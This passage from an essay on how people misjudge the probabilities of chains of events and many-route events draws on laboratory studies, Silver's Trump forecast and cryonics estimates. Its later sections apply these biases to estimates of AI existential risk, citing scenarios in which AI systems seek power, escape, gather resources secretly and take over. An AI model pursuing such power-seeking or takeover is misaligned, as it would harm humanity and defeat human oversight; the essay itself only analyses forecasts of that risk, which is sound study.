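In the car experiment, by contrast, the researchers did not compare people's estimates with records of real breakdowns. People who saw fewer branches thought a failure was less likely, but the shortened tree may have made their estimates too low, or the full tree may have made the other group's too high.

To find out, researchers need events for which they know the true frequency of both the whole and the parts. *Facts vs. Fears* includes data of this type, from studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. Some of the causes were broad categories and others were specific:

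| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 |
| Tornadoes | 99 | 564 |
| Floods | 205 | 736 |
| Stomach cancer | 95,120 | 3,283 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 45,609 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 88,879 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 88,838 |

In this study, people both overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the broad categories. But they also underestimated common causes such as stomach cancer, so the total for a list of causes can be too high or too low, depending on which causes are listed. The estimates for botulism, tornadoes and floods add up to almost five times the true number of deaths from those causes. The estimates for leukemia and for breast, lung and stomach cancer add up to less than a tenth of the true number for those cancers.

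These figures are only a partial test of unpacking. In one study, the researchers told people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, which may have pulled the other estimates towards that number. Everyone also judged both the broad and the specific causes. A cleaner experiment would ask one group to estimate the whole without a list of its parts, a second group to estimate the whole with the list, and other groups to estimate one part each, then compare the estimates with the records. It could also split one cause into two without adding any information, to measure how much splitting alone raises estimates.

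Events that have not happened yet have no records to check, and a single forecast cannot show whether people overestimate the individual routes or underestimate the whole event. Researchers would need many forecasts on questions that later resolve. People's estimates for routes are too high if the routes they give a 10% chance happen only 5% of the time, and their estimates for whole events are too low if the events they give a 10% chance happen 20% of the time.

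## Multiplying and adding stage estimates

Multiplying stage estimates removes the error people make when they combine probabilities by intuition, which accounted for most of the students' error in Nilsson's first experiment.

Multiplying stage estimates does not correct errors in them. It also gives the wrong answer if the forecaster ignores how the stages affect each other or leaves out other ways the event could happen. These errors often make the calculated estimate for a chain too low, whereas people who judge the chain as a whole tend to estimate too high.

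### How stage errors build up

A forecaster who puts a stage at 72% when its true probability is 80% has made a fairly small mistake, since the estimate is still 90% of the true value. But if the forecaster does this at each of six stages, the product is only $0.9^6 = 0.53$ of the chain's true probability. The table shows the product as a percentage of the correct answer:

| Number of stages | Every estimate 10% too low | Every estimate 10% too high |
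|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 121% |
| 6 | 53% | 177% |
| 10 | 35% | 259% |

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, warn that errors in the same direction can be "explosive". Multiplying even two estimates that are each 20% too high gives an answer 44% too high.

Errors in different directions distort the product much less. Suppose six independent estimates are each wrong by a factor of 1.25 and equally likely to be too high or too low. There is a 31% chance that three errors go each way and cancel, and a 78% chance that the product is within a factor of 1.6 of the truth. If all six errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 3.8. This is a danger for a forecaster who is generally pessimistic or who has misunderstood something that matters at every stage. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the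 random error in a calculated estimate, which shows when a calculated estimate will be more consistent than a direct one.

Adding estimates doesn't compound proportional errors the way multiplying does. If an event can happen by several mutually exclusive routes, and every estimate is 10% too high, the sum is also 10% too high, however many routes there are. But people rarely judge small probabilities that accurately. Suppose ten such routes each have a 1% chance and a forecaster gives each one 2%. Each estimate is one percentage point too high, so the total is 20% instead of 10%.

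The same mistakes in stage estimates can lower the estimate for a chain and raise the estimate for a many-route event. If a machine has six independent parts, each with a 98% chance of lasting the year, and an engineer puts each chance at 95%, the engineer's figures give a 74% chance that all six last and a 26% chance that at least one fails. The true figures are 89% and 11%. When people judge the whole event directly, they make the opposite errors, overestimating the chance that all the parts last and underestimating the chance that at least one fails.

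### Stages that depend on the same thing

Now consider a project with six stages, all of which depend on whether the underlying technology is sound. If it is, each stage has a 0.9 chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 0.3 chance. Nobody knows which is true, and the odds are even. Taken alone, every stage has a 0.6 chance of success, and multiplying six of these gives $0.6^6 = 0.047$. The correct method is to work out the chain for each case and average the results:

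$$\frac{0.9^6 + 0.3^6}{2} = 0.27$$

The simple product is too low by a factor of almost six. It ignores what each success reveals about the technology:

| Stage | Chance that the technology is sound, given success so far | Chance that this stage succeeds | Chance of getting this far and succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
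| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 90% | 27% |

Multiplying the conditional probabilities in the third column gives the right answer, but a forecaster who knows this rule can still adjust the estimates too little. Someone who raised each estimate from 60% by only half as much as the evidence justified would get 12%, less than half the true figure.

Dependence of this kind lowers the probability of a many-route event. Suppose a factory has ten machines, and nobody knows whether its maintenance is good or bad. With good maintenance each machine has a 0.01 chance of breaking down this year, and with bad maintenance a 0.09 chance. Again the odds are even, so each machine has a 0.05 chance overall. Treating the machines as independent gives a $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$ chance of at least one breakdown, but the correct figure is

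$$1 - \frac{0.99^{10} + 0.91^{10}}{2} = 0.35$$

The expected number of breakdowns is 0.5 by either method. But breakdowns tend to cluster in badly maintained factories, so fewer factories have any.

In both examples, dependence moves the probability of the compound event closer to that of a single stage. If the project's stages always succeeded or failed together, the whole project would be as likely to succeed as one stage, and someone who gave the stage probability as their estimate for the project would be right. An estimate for the whole event that is higher than the simple product is therefore not always a mistake. A manager who gave the six-stage project a 25% chance would be almost correct, even though that estimate is more than five times the product.

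Dependence could not justify people's high estimates in the spinner and marble experiments with independent draws. Many real plans have stages that depend on the same people, money or technology, so estimating above the simple product may do less harm outside the laboratory. Dependence can also make the simple product too high, as it did when drawn marbles were not put back in the bag.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

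In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and $0.5^6$ is about 2%.

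By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to argue that people should not make forecasts this way at all. He identified three faults in the method.

The most important problem is a failure to condition on earlier successes. Silver's probabilities for the late stages seem to have reflected what he believed about Trump in August, not what he would believe after Trump had won repeatedly. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should condition on earlier stages find it hard to imagine being that surprised, so they update much less in a hypothetical case than they would in reality. Nate Soares adds, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*,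 that if the first stages on a list made in advance come true, the reasoning behind the list was probably right about something. A sceptic should then have more confidence in that reasoning for the remaining stages.

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that forecasters overlook ways an event could happen without passing every stage on their list. If a stage has a 50% chance of success, and there is a 40% chance of getting round it when it fails, the probability of passing that point is 70%. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, but Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had expected in the sixth.

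The remaining fault is a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and a sceptic divides it into 20 stages with equal conditional probabilities. Each stage must then have a probability of about 99.5%. A sceptic who thinks it overconfident to give any stage more than 95% will end up with $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, for the event. Anyone who wants a lower answer can add more stages. Soares makes a similar point about giving every stage 50%, which produces 12.5% with three stages and about 1.5% with six.

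However, this reluctance lowers the product only if the true conditional probabilities are high. A forecaster who avoids extremes will also say 10% when the truth is 2%, which makes the product five times too high. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether most stages in the chain are likely or unlikely.

The Trump forecast is also weaker evidence for the fallacy than it first appears. Candidates with a 2% chance sometimes win. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, but traders in March also knew how Trump had passed the first four stages. A candidate who dominates the early primaries has much better prospects than one who barely survives them, though both count as having passed.

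Changing only the last two stages would also have left the original forecast low. With a 74% chance for those two together and 50% for each of the first four, the answer would have been 4.6%. Silver would have needed to give the early stages higher probabilities too to get a much higher figure. The Washington Times (2016) reported that in May 2016 Silver recalled an initial estimate of 5% and said it had been fair to be sceptical at first. He also wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that it was possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

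### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day live again. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and estimated the chance of each. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), he replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He said he had left out other routes because he thought they were all very unlikely. He also said that he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had been high enough, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

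Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine fully what the world would be like if several earlier steps had gone well, and he considered this a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. He also conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. People in the experiments on lists made a similar mistake when they gave each listed possibility too much weight.

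A comment published with Yudkowsky's essay shows how much work the conditioning can take. On Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop a way to revive people. To allow for this properly, Kaufman would have had to revise nearly all of about 30 estimates.

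He argued more broadly that two examples are too few to establish a fallacy. He noted that businesses routinely estimate the share of potential customers who will get through each step towards a purchase and multiply the results. He thought this works much better than guessing the overall share. This is a fair counterexample, but multiplication is easier here because a business can often count how many people complete each step. These counts are already conditional, like the success rates for drug trials. Nobody has such counts for a chain of events that has never happened.

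The examples people cite may also be unrepresentative. When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of six stages, gets 2%, and the event does not happen, few people write about it. A fair test would collect many such forecasts before the outcomes were known and check whether events with calculated probabilities of about 2% happened much more often than that.

A later dispute shows how much the omitted routes can matter. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI would be cheap and capable enough to do almost all human work. They got 0.4%. The five probabilities for technical and industrial progress multiply to about 1%, and the five for avoiding setbacks such as a war or a pandemic multiply to 38%.

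A critic replied that unexpected events could also speed up progress. Adding three such events, each with a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, raised the total to more than 14%. With a 1% chance for each, the total would still be about 3%. But the critic accepted that if AI would otherwise miss the date by decades, an event that delays it is much easier to imagine than one that makes up the lost time.

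Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the charge of fallacy by saying that each of their estimates assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. They gave a 46% chance that enough chips and power would be available, and said the figure would have been far lower without that assumption. The critic thought the conditions were unclear. He argued that if the five technical steps succeeded, they would probably do so only shortly before 2043, leaving little time for a war to interfere, yet the forecast gave a 62% chance of a setback. The two forecasters explained that they meant the chance of a setback, including a setback in the 2020s, in a world that was otherwise on course. "Given the earlier stages" is easy to interpret when stages follow each other in time, as in drug trials, but ambiguous when they overlap.

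### The same fault in arguments with many routes

Critics can reply that someone who wants an event to look likely can list many ways for it to happen and give each a modest probability. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, so the probability of at least one is just under 10%. Someone who estimates each at 5%, thinking that suitably cautious, would get 40%. Fischhoff's spinner experiments suggest that people make errors of this size, since they put a single event with a 0.2% chance at between 0.7% and 1%. For 50 independent events with that same 0.2% chance, an estimate of 0.8% each gives a 33% chance of at least one, when the correct figure is under 10%.

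Kaufman gives an example with only two routes. A person might estimate a 50% chance of war, but also a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. These figures are consistent only if the country would fight both or neither. Anyone who finds that implausible can argue from the same estimates that war is more likely than not.

People often hear that something could happen in many ways and conclude, without doing this arithmetic, that it must be likely. The argument is sound if the routes have substantial probabilities and do not all depend on the same assumption. If they all depend on one assumption, listing more routes may add very little to the probability.

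A chain of events fails if any one of its steps fails, so its failure is an event with many routes. The two abuses can therefore be the same argument in different words. For example, a list of 20 things that must go right for cryonics to work is also a list of 20 ways it could fail.

In criticising the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI risk, Soares suggested that a forecaster who lists what must happen for a catastrophe should also list what must happen to avoid one. If multiplying the probabilities in each list gives 5% both times, at least one breakdown is badly wrong. Carlsmith found the idea helpful but replied that some claims do require more coincidences than their opposites. Being struck by lightning while winning the lottery requires two unlikely events at once, but there are many ordinary ways to avoid it. Writing the alternative as a chain would be misleading,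 because most of the steps listed as necessary would not be.

### Are calculated forecasts more accurate?

Few experiments have compared the two methods on forecasts of real events. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) came closest to a direct test in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They asked 36 people to forecast compound events and to estimate the probabilities and conditional probabilities of the parts, then calculated a second set of compound forecasts from those estimates.

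The calculated forecasts were no better in calibration (whether events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time) or resolution (how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't). Wright and colleagues were also surprised to find that people forecast compound events about as well as simple ones. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small advantage for calculation. But if people had badly misjudged these compound events, as people did in laboratory studies, correct arithmetic should have helped unless errors in the component estimates cancelled the benefit.

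A different kind of calculation did better. In two experiments for *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students answered 32 general knowledge questions directly, and also by way of a related event. To see how this works, imagine someone judging whether a parliament will pass a bill. The person might estimate an 80% chance if the government wins the next election, a 20% chance if it loses, and a 70% chance that it wins. The overall probability is

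$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

The students' calculated answers were more accurate and more consistent than their direct ones, apparently because the calculation reduced random errors and made the answers less extreme. But this calculation is a weighted average, so the result always lies between the two conditional estimates, and their random errors partly cancel. In a chain, every extra stage makes the answer smaller and adds another error. The fact that averaging over two scenarios helped is therefore little reason to expect that multiplying six stages will help too.

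More research exists on estimating quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. MacGregor and Armstrong had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying parts. They measured error as the number of times an estimate was too high or too low, so an error of 2 means either double or half the correct answer:

| Quantity | Correct answer | Average error, direct | Average error, multiplied |
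|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Multiplying estimates of the parts greatly improved the estimates of most very large, unfamiliar numbers, but worsened the estimates of three of the four smaller quantities. It worked badly on the immigration question because people disagreed as much about each part as about the final answer. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, breaking up a problem helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors do not all go in the same direction.

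They suggest that "extreme" could also include very small numbers, such as the risk of dying from botulism. If so, multiplication might help most with very unlikely chains, where Fischhoff's participants overestimated by the largest factor. This is an extrapolation, because none of the ten questions asked for a probability.

Two more recent studies used forecasts of real events, but neither multiplied the stages of a chain. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in Spain to predict three decisions, including whether the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. After forecasting directly, participants estimated May's chance of winning and the lowest chance at which she would call the election. The researchers then used four formulas to predict her decision from these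 two numbers.

Three of the formulas had better Brier scores than the direct forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The formula that always predicted either 0% or 100%, or 50% for a tie, did worse. The three better formulas improved the scores of poor forecasters but worsened those of the best ones. One of the three can only give answers between 27% and 73%, whatever people estimate. Some of the improvement probably came from making badly informed people less confident. Around half of the recomposed forecasts still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

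Gomez and colleagues also asked participants for a second direct forecast after they had thought about the parts. Most people did not change their answers, but the changed forecasts had Brier scores about 0.05 better on average. Thinking about the parts may therefore help even without any calculation.

AI forecasters may benefit in a similar way. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro forecast the answers to 500 questions about events in late 2025. For one set of forecasts, another AI model researched and answered three to five related subquestions for each event. Gemini was given these results but did not have to multiply them. With the subquestions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and its forecasts did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions.

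The improvement came entirely from better calibration, and the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The subquestions also involved extra research, most of it done two days later, so the extra information may explain the gain. Bosse and colleagues intended the experiment to test whether more effort improves forecasts, not whether multiplying does.

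Extra effort could also affect human studies, because people who estimate six stages will probably think for longer than people who give one number. In *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, the blogger niplav proposes an experiment that would control for this. Four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, spending 20 minutes on each and using a randomly chosen method. The experiment would take less than six hours, but 70 forecasts would reveal only a large difference between methods, since even 500 questions left some doubt about whether Gemini's subquestions helped.

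Forecasters can use both methods by adjusting all their estimates, for the parts and the whole, until they obey the rules of probability. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that such adjustments always improved accuracy. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) also cites recent evidence that more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, although Wright and colleagues had found no close relationship between the two.

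When the whole-event estimate and the calculated estimate disagree, it helps to compare the stage probabilities they imply. If a chain has six equally likely stages, a whole-event estimate of 25% implies a conditional probability of about 79% for each, while a calculated estimate of 5% implies about 61%. The forecaster can then look for a reason why later stages would be 79% likely once the earlier ones had succeeded, or for a route that the list left out. If there is neither, the 25% is probably too high.

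## Which way the bias pushes AI risk estimates under each framing

Forecasters can describe an AI catastrophe as a chain of events or as something that could happen by many routes. They can describe a good outcome in the same two ways. All four descriptions may concern the same future, but someone who judges the whole event by intuition tends to overestimate the risk under two of them and underestimate it under the other two. Forecasters who calculate the risk from its parts often make the opposite mistake.

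### Four ways to describe the risk

The best-known chain leading to catastrophe comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion and scientific research, and that can make plans and understand what power would let them do. These systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of what humanity's future could be worth, if six premises all hold by 2070:

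| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
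| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

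Other writers start from the number of ways things could go wrong. Sotala (2018) writes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that most discussion of AI risk followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics can fairly object that this story has many details, and people who focus on it may miss the alternatives. An AI's makers might instead release it to make money or because they think it is safe. It might stay officially under control at a company where nobody dares to ignore its advice. It would not have to be superintelligent in every respect if it were good enough at, say, biological warfare.

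A good outcome can also depend on a chain of events. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, lists what he thinks has to go right for humanity to survive. There must be a way to use AI to prevent other AI systems from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know about it and have enough time to carry it out. Researchers must work out how to make the AI safe. The organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and must not leak its technology. Soares calls ruin "disjunctive" because any one of these failures could be enough to cause it, and he puts its probability above 90%.

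In the fourth description, any one of several safeguards can secure a good outcome. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) names four. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

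Carlsmith's and Soares's arguments have different logical structures, but each can be described as either a chain of events or a list of alternative routes, depending on whether one asks about catastrophe or safety. Carlsmith's chain breaks if any premise is false, so each premise is also a way humanity might stay safe. Soares lists things that must all go right, and the failure of any one of them is a route to catastrophe.

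### The direction of the error

People's estimates for a compound event tend to stay too close to the probability of a single stage. That makes a chain seem too likely and a many-route event too unlikely. When the compound event is a good outcome, the effect on the risk is reversed:

| Description | Error in a whole-event estimate of the risk | Typical error in a calculated estimate of the risk |
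|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires every stage | Too high | Too low, because the forecaster allows too little for earlier stages or overlooks other routes |
| Catastrophe can happen by any route | Too low | Too high, because the forecaster gives every minor route a few per cent or ignores shared causes |
| A good outcome requires every step | Too low | Too high, because the forecaster treats the steps as independent or overlooks other ways to succeed |
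| Any safeguard secures a good outcome | Too high | Too low if the safeguards share a weakness, too high if the list leaves some out |

The middle column is based on the experiments with marbles and spinners, and on the finding that people's numerical estimates for an event and its opposite usually add up to about 100%. The last column is less reliable because it depends on which mistakes a forecaster makes. For example, someone who leaves a necessary stage out of a catastrophe chain will overestimate the risk.

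The direction of the bias depends on whether all the listed conditions must hold or any one is enough, not on whether the question is worded in terms of "catastrophe" or "survival".

### Two risks that look the same

If Carlsmith's six figures are correct, the probability of the whole chain is their product, 5.1%. A person who started from the lowest of the six, 40%, and moved only halfway to 5.1% would estimate 23%, more than four times the correct figure.

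If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Someone who starts from 5% and adjusts only halfway to the correct answer gets about 23%, which is far too low.

Two people could therefore agree on a 23% risk when one of them should say 5% and the other 40%. Averaging their answers would not correct either error. Their agreement depends heavily on the assumption that each moves only halfway to the correct answer. If they moved nine-tenths of the way, they would say 9% and 37%.

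The spinner experiments give some idea of which assumption is more realistic. On average, Fischhoff's participants estimated 32% for chains with a true probability of 12.5%, and 13.5% for chains with a true probability of 1.6%. Interpolating between those results on a logarithmic scale gives about 22% for a chain as unlikely as Carlsmith's. The same method gives about 8% for the participants Fischhoff classed as coherent. Moving halfway is therefore roughly what the average participant did, while the coherent participants moved roughly nine-tenths of the way. But these chains had only three stages, and participants could see the probability of each.

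A constant yearly risk works like the ten routes. At 1% a year it reaches 26% over thirty years, as in the flood example, and someone who started from 1% and adjusted halfway to 26% would say 14%. Surviving all thirty years is a chain of thirty stages, each with a 99% chance. Most people would probably find "99% safe every year" reassuring, even though the chance of disaster over the thirty years is still 26%.

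### Where the explanations disagree

These examples assume anchoring. The next table adds the answers of someone who takes a plain average of the stages, and of someone whose judgments follow the noise model, on which random error pulls estimates towards one half. (The noise level *d* is 0.25, as before.)

| Risk | Correct answer | Anchoring, halfway | Plain average | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
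| Carlsmith's six premises | 5% | 23% | 64% | 28% |
| Ten independent 5% routes | 40% | 23% | 5% | 45% |
| 1% a year for thirty years | 26% | 14% | 1% | 38% |

Anchoring, averaging and noise all predict that people will overestimate the probability of Carlsmith's chain. For the other two risks, anchoring and averaging predict an underestimate, while noise predicts an overestimate.

In the noise model, the error depends only on how likely the event is. Under all four descriptions, people will overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe if the true risk is below 50% and underestimate it if the true risk is above 50%. Using this model to correct their estimates would therefore require knowing whether the true risk is above or below 50%, which is much of what people disagree about.

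The noise model probably isn't the best guide here, because it describes people counting remembered cases and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. However, people also overestimate very small probabilities of single events, as they did with Fischhoff's 0.2% spinner. Someone who thinks the true risk is a fraction of a percent therefore has some reason to expect overestimates, even if catastrophe could come by many routes.

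### When each route is a chain

A realistic model of AI risk combines chains of events with alternative routes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that occurs if two conditions both hold or if a third one does. Sotala's scenarios also have this form. One of his routes, which he calls the classic takeover, is a chain in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, escapes, builds up resources in secret and then defeats humanity.

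Fischhoff's question about winning at least once in twelve sets of three spinners also had this structure, and people's errors about the chains roughly cancelled their errors about the routes. If people judge AI risk the same way, the bias may not push their overall estimates in any particular direction.

The routes may also overlap. Sotala (2016) points out in an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, that an AI that had gradually gained great power could later find a way to make itself much stronger. Such a future belongs to two scenarios, so adding their probabilities would count it twice.

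The 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* considers several ways AI could go badly and warns that a remedy for one may make another worse. For instance, restricting access to powerful models might prevent misuse, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. If tight restrictions cut the chance of disastrous misuse from 12% to 4% but raised the chance of a disastrous concentration of power from 4% to 12%, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 15.5% with or without the restrictions. An official who considered only misuse would think the policy had removed two-thirds of the risk.

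### The case that people underestimate the risk

Yudkowsky applied the bias to human extinction in a 2008 book chapter on cognitive biases and global risks. He calls extinction within a century a disjunctive event because any of the dangers discussed in the book could cause it, as could something nobody foresaw. On this view, people who judge the chance of extinction as a whole will tend to underestimate it.

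He also describes an experiment by Johnson and colleagues from 1993, in which business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Different groups considered different cover:

| Cover | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Flight home from Thailand | $17.19 |
| Flights in both directions | $13.90 |
| Whole trip | $7.44 |

The students offered the least for the policy that covered the most. This fits the idea that people undervalue a broad set of dangers, but the students gave prices, not probabilities. They may have found an attack on a particular flight easier to picture, in which case the cause would be vividness rather than a failure to add up routes.

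The marble experiments support Yudkowsky's argument most clearly when there are many routes, each with a moderate probability. They support it less well if extinction is very unlikely, since people overestimate tiny probabilities. Ten independent dangers with a 0.02% chance each would give a total of about 0.2%, the same as the chance on the single spinner, which people estimated at up to 1%.

He also considers detailed reassurances, such as the claim that a technology is safe "because A, B, C, D, and E", when the failure of any one could end the human species. If each has a 90% chance of holding, all five hold only 59% of the time, so the true risk is 41%. Someone who started from 90% and adjusted only halfway to 59% would put safety at 75% and the risk at 25%.

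This criticism applies if safety requires all five claims to be true, in which case the list sounds more reassuring than it should. But the claims may describe five separate safeguards, any of which would be enough. If each has a 50% chance of working and they are independent, the risk is only about 3%, and a listener will tend to overestimate it. The same five sentences could support either reading, and only knowledge of the technology can settle which is correct. Yudkowsky himself warned that people who look for biases only in arguments they dislike can end up reasoning worse than before.

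### Soares and Carlsmith on who gets the chain

Soares criticised Carlsmith's calculation in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In an appendix, Carlsmith had restated his argument in positive terms, giving a 35% chance that nobody could build the systems in question, a 20% chance that incentives would be weak if they could, and so on. The chance that at least one of the six safeguards would hold came to about 95%, the same forecast as before. Soares pointed out that the structure was also the same. Someone who gives every item 50% will get a risk of 1.6% from either version.

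Soares wanted to see a chain for survival instead. His example had three conditions: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes safety seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he said were not his own figures, give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% risk. Moderate-looking numbers can therefore produce a low risk or a high one, depending on which outcome the forecaster describes as a chain.

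Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions. This matters a great deal to the result. If there were a 30% chance of survival whenever at least one condition failed, the total would be

$$0.225 + 0.775 \times 0.30 = 0.46$$

and the risk would be 54%. He also doubted that his own chain left out most of the danger. Nearly every story of AI taking power, he argued, involves powerful systems, enormous damage and the loss of human control, so he did not expect more than half of the risk to come from cases that break his premises.

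Critics of Soares could make a further complaint about his 2022 argument, namely that the things he lists are not independent. He accepts this. In his view, they depend heavily on how competent humanity is, and however many problems he lists, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about that. An example shows how much this could matter:

- There is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 95% chance of getting each of ten things right.
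- Otherwise, each of the ten has an even chance.

Each step taken alone then has a 54.5% chance of success, and multiplying ten of these gives a 0.2% chance of survival. The correct figure is 6%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where humanity is competent. The risk is above 90% either way, but the error makes survival look about 26 times less likely than it is.

A commenter on Soares's essay, titotal, noticed that it never states a necessary step in the argument, that a rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Ruin therefore requires a short chain of events, in which the precautions fail and the AI then defeats humanity. If all the precautions failed 95% of the time but humans could still stop the AI in 30% of those cases, the risk would be about 67%, not 95%.

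The experiments suggest that readers who hear Soares's list and judge the overall chance of survival will put it higher than their own beliefs about each step imply. The experiments can't show that those beliefs are right, and they are not evidence for a figure of 90%. They also can't establish whether survival or catastrophe requires more things to happen.

### Lifland's goal states

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, also thought its framing would lead to low risk estimates. Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, whereas Lifland preferred to ask how it could reach a stable situation in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He argued that Carlsmith's question makes people think about whether particular AI systems will take over, but safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys one that does.

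An error of intuition about a single premise can distort an estimate calculated for the whole chain. Carlsmith's fourth premise says that *some* deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, which is an event with many routes. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%, close to the 65% that Carlsmith gives. A forecaster who started from 5% and moved only halfway toward 64% would say 35%, which would cut the result for the whole chain from 5.1% to 2.8%.

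But Lifland's remedy may not have the effect he expected. Reaching a stable, safe situation requires a chain of things to go right, and people tend to overestimate the probability of a chain when they judge it as a whole. Asking them directly for the chance of reaching safety could therefore lower their estimate of the risk. It would raise the estimate only if they worked through the steps, or if thinking about the goal made them notice obstacles they had missed.

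Lifland's disagreement with Carlsmith did not depend on the new framing either, since he got 30% using his own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith objected that the chance of a good future is too broad a question, because it includes issues such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended. Lifland answered that forecasters could still ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent obvious catastrophes.

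### The case that people overestimate the risk

Carlsmith accepted that multiplying many premises can produce biased answers, but argued that forecasting the conclusion directly, or compressing the argument into very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen. This argument has the most direct experimental support of any in the debate. People who judged three-stage chains as a whole overestimated their probability in study after study, and Nilsson's students did better when they could see their estimates for the parts.

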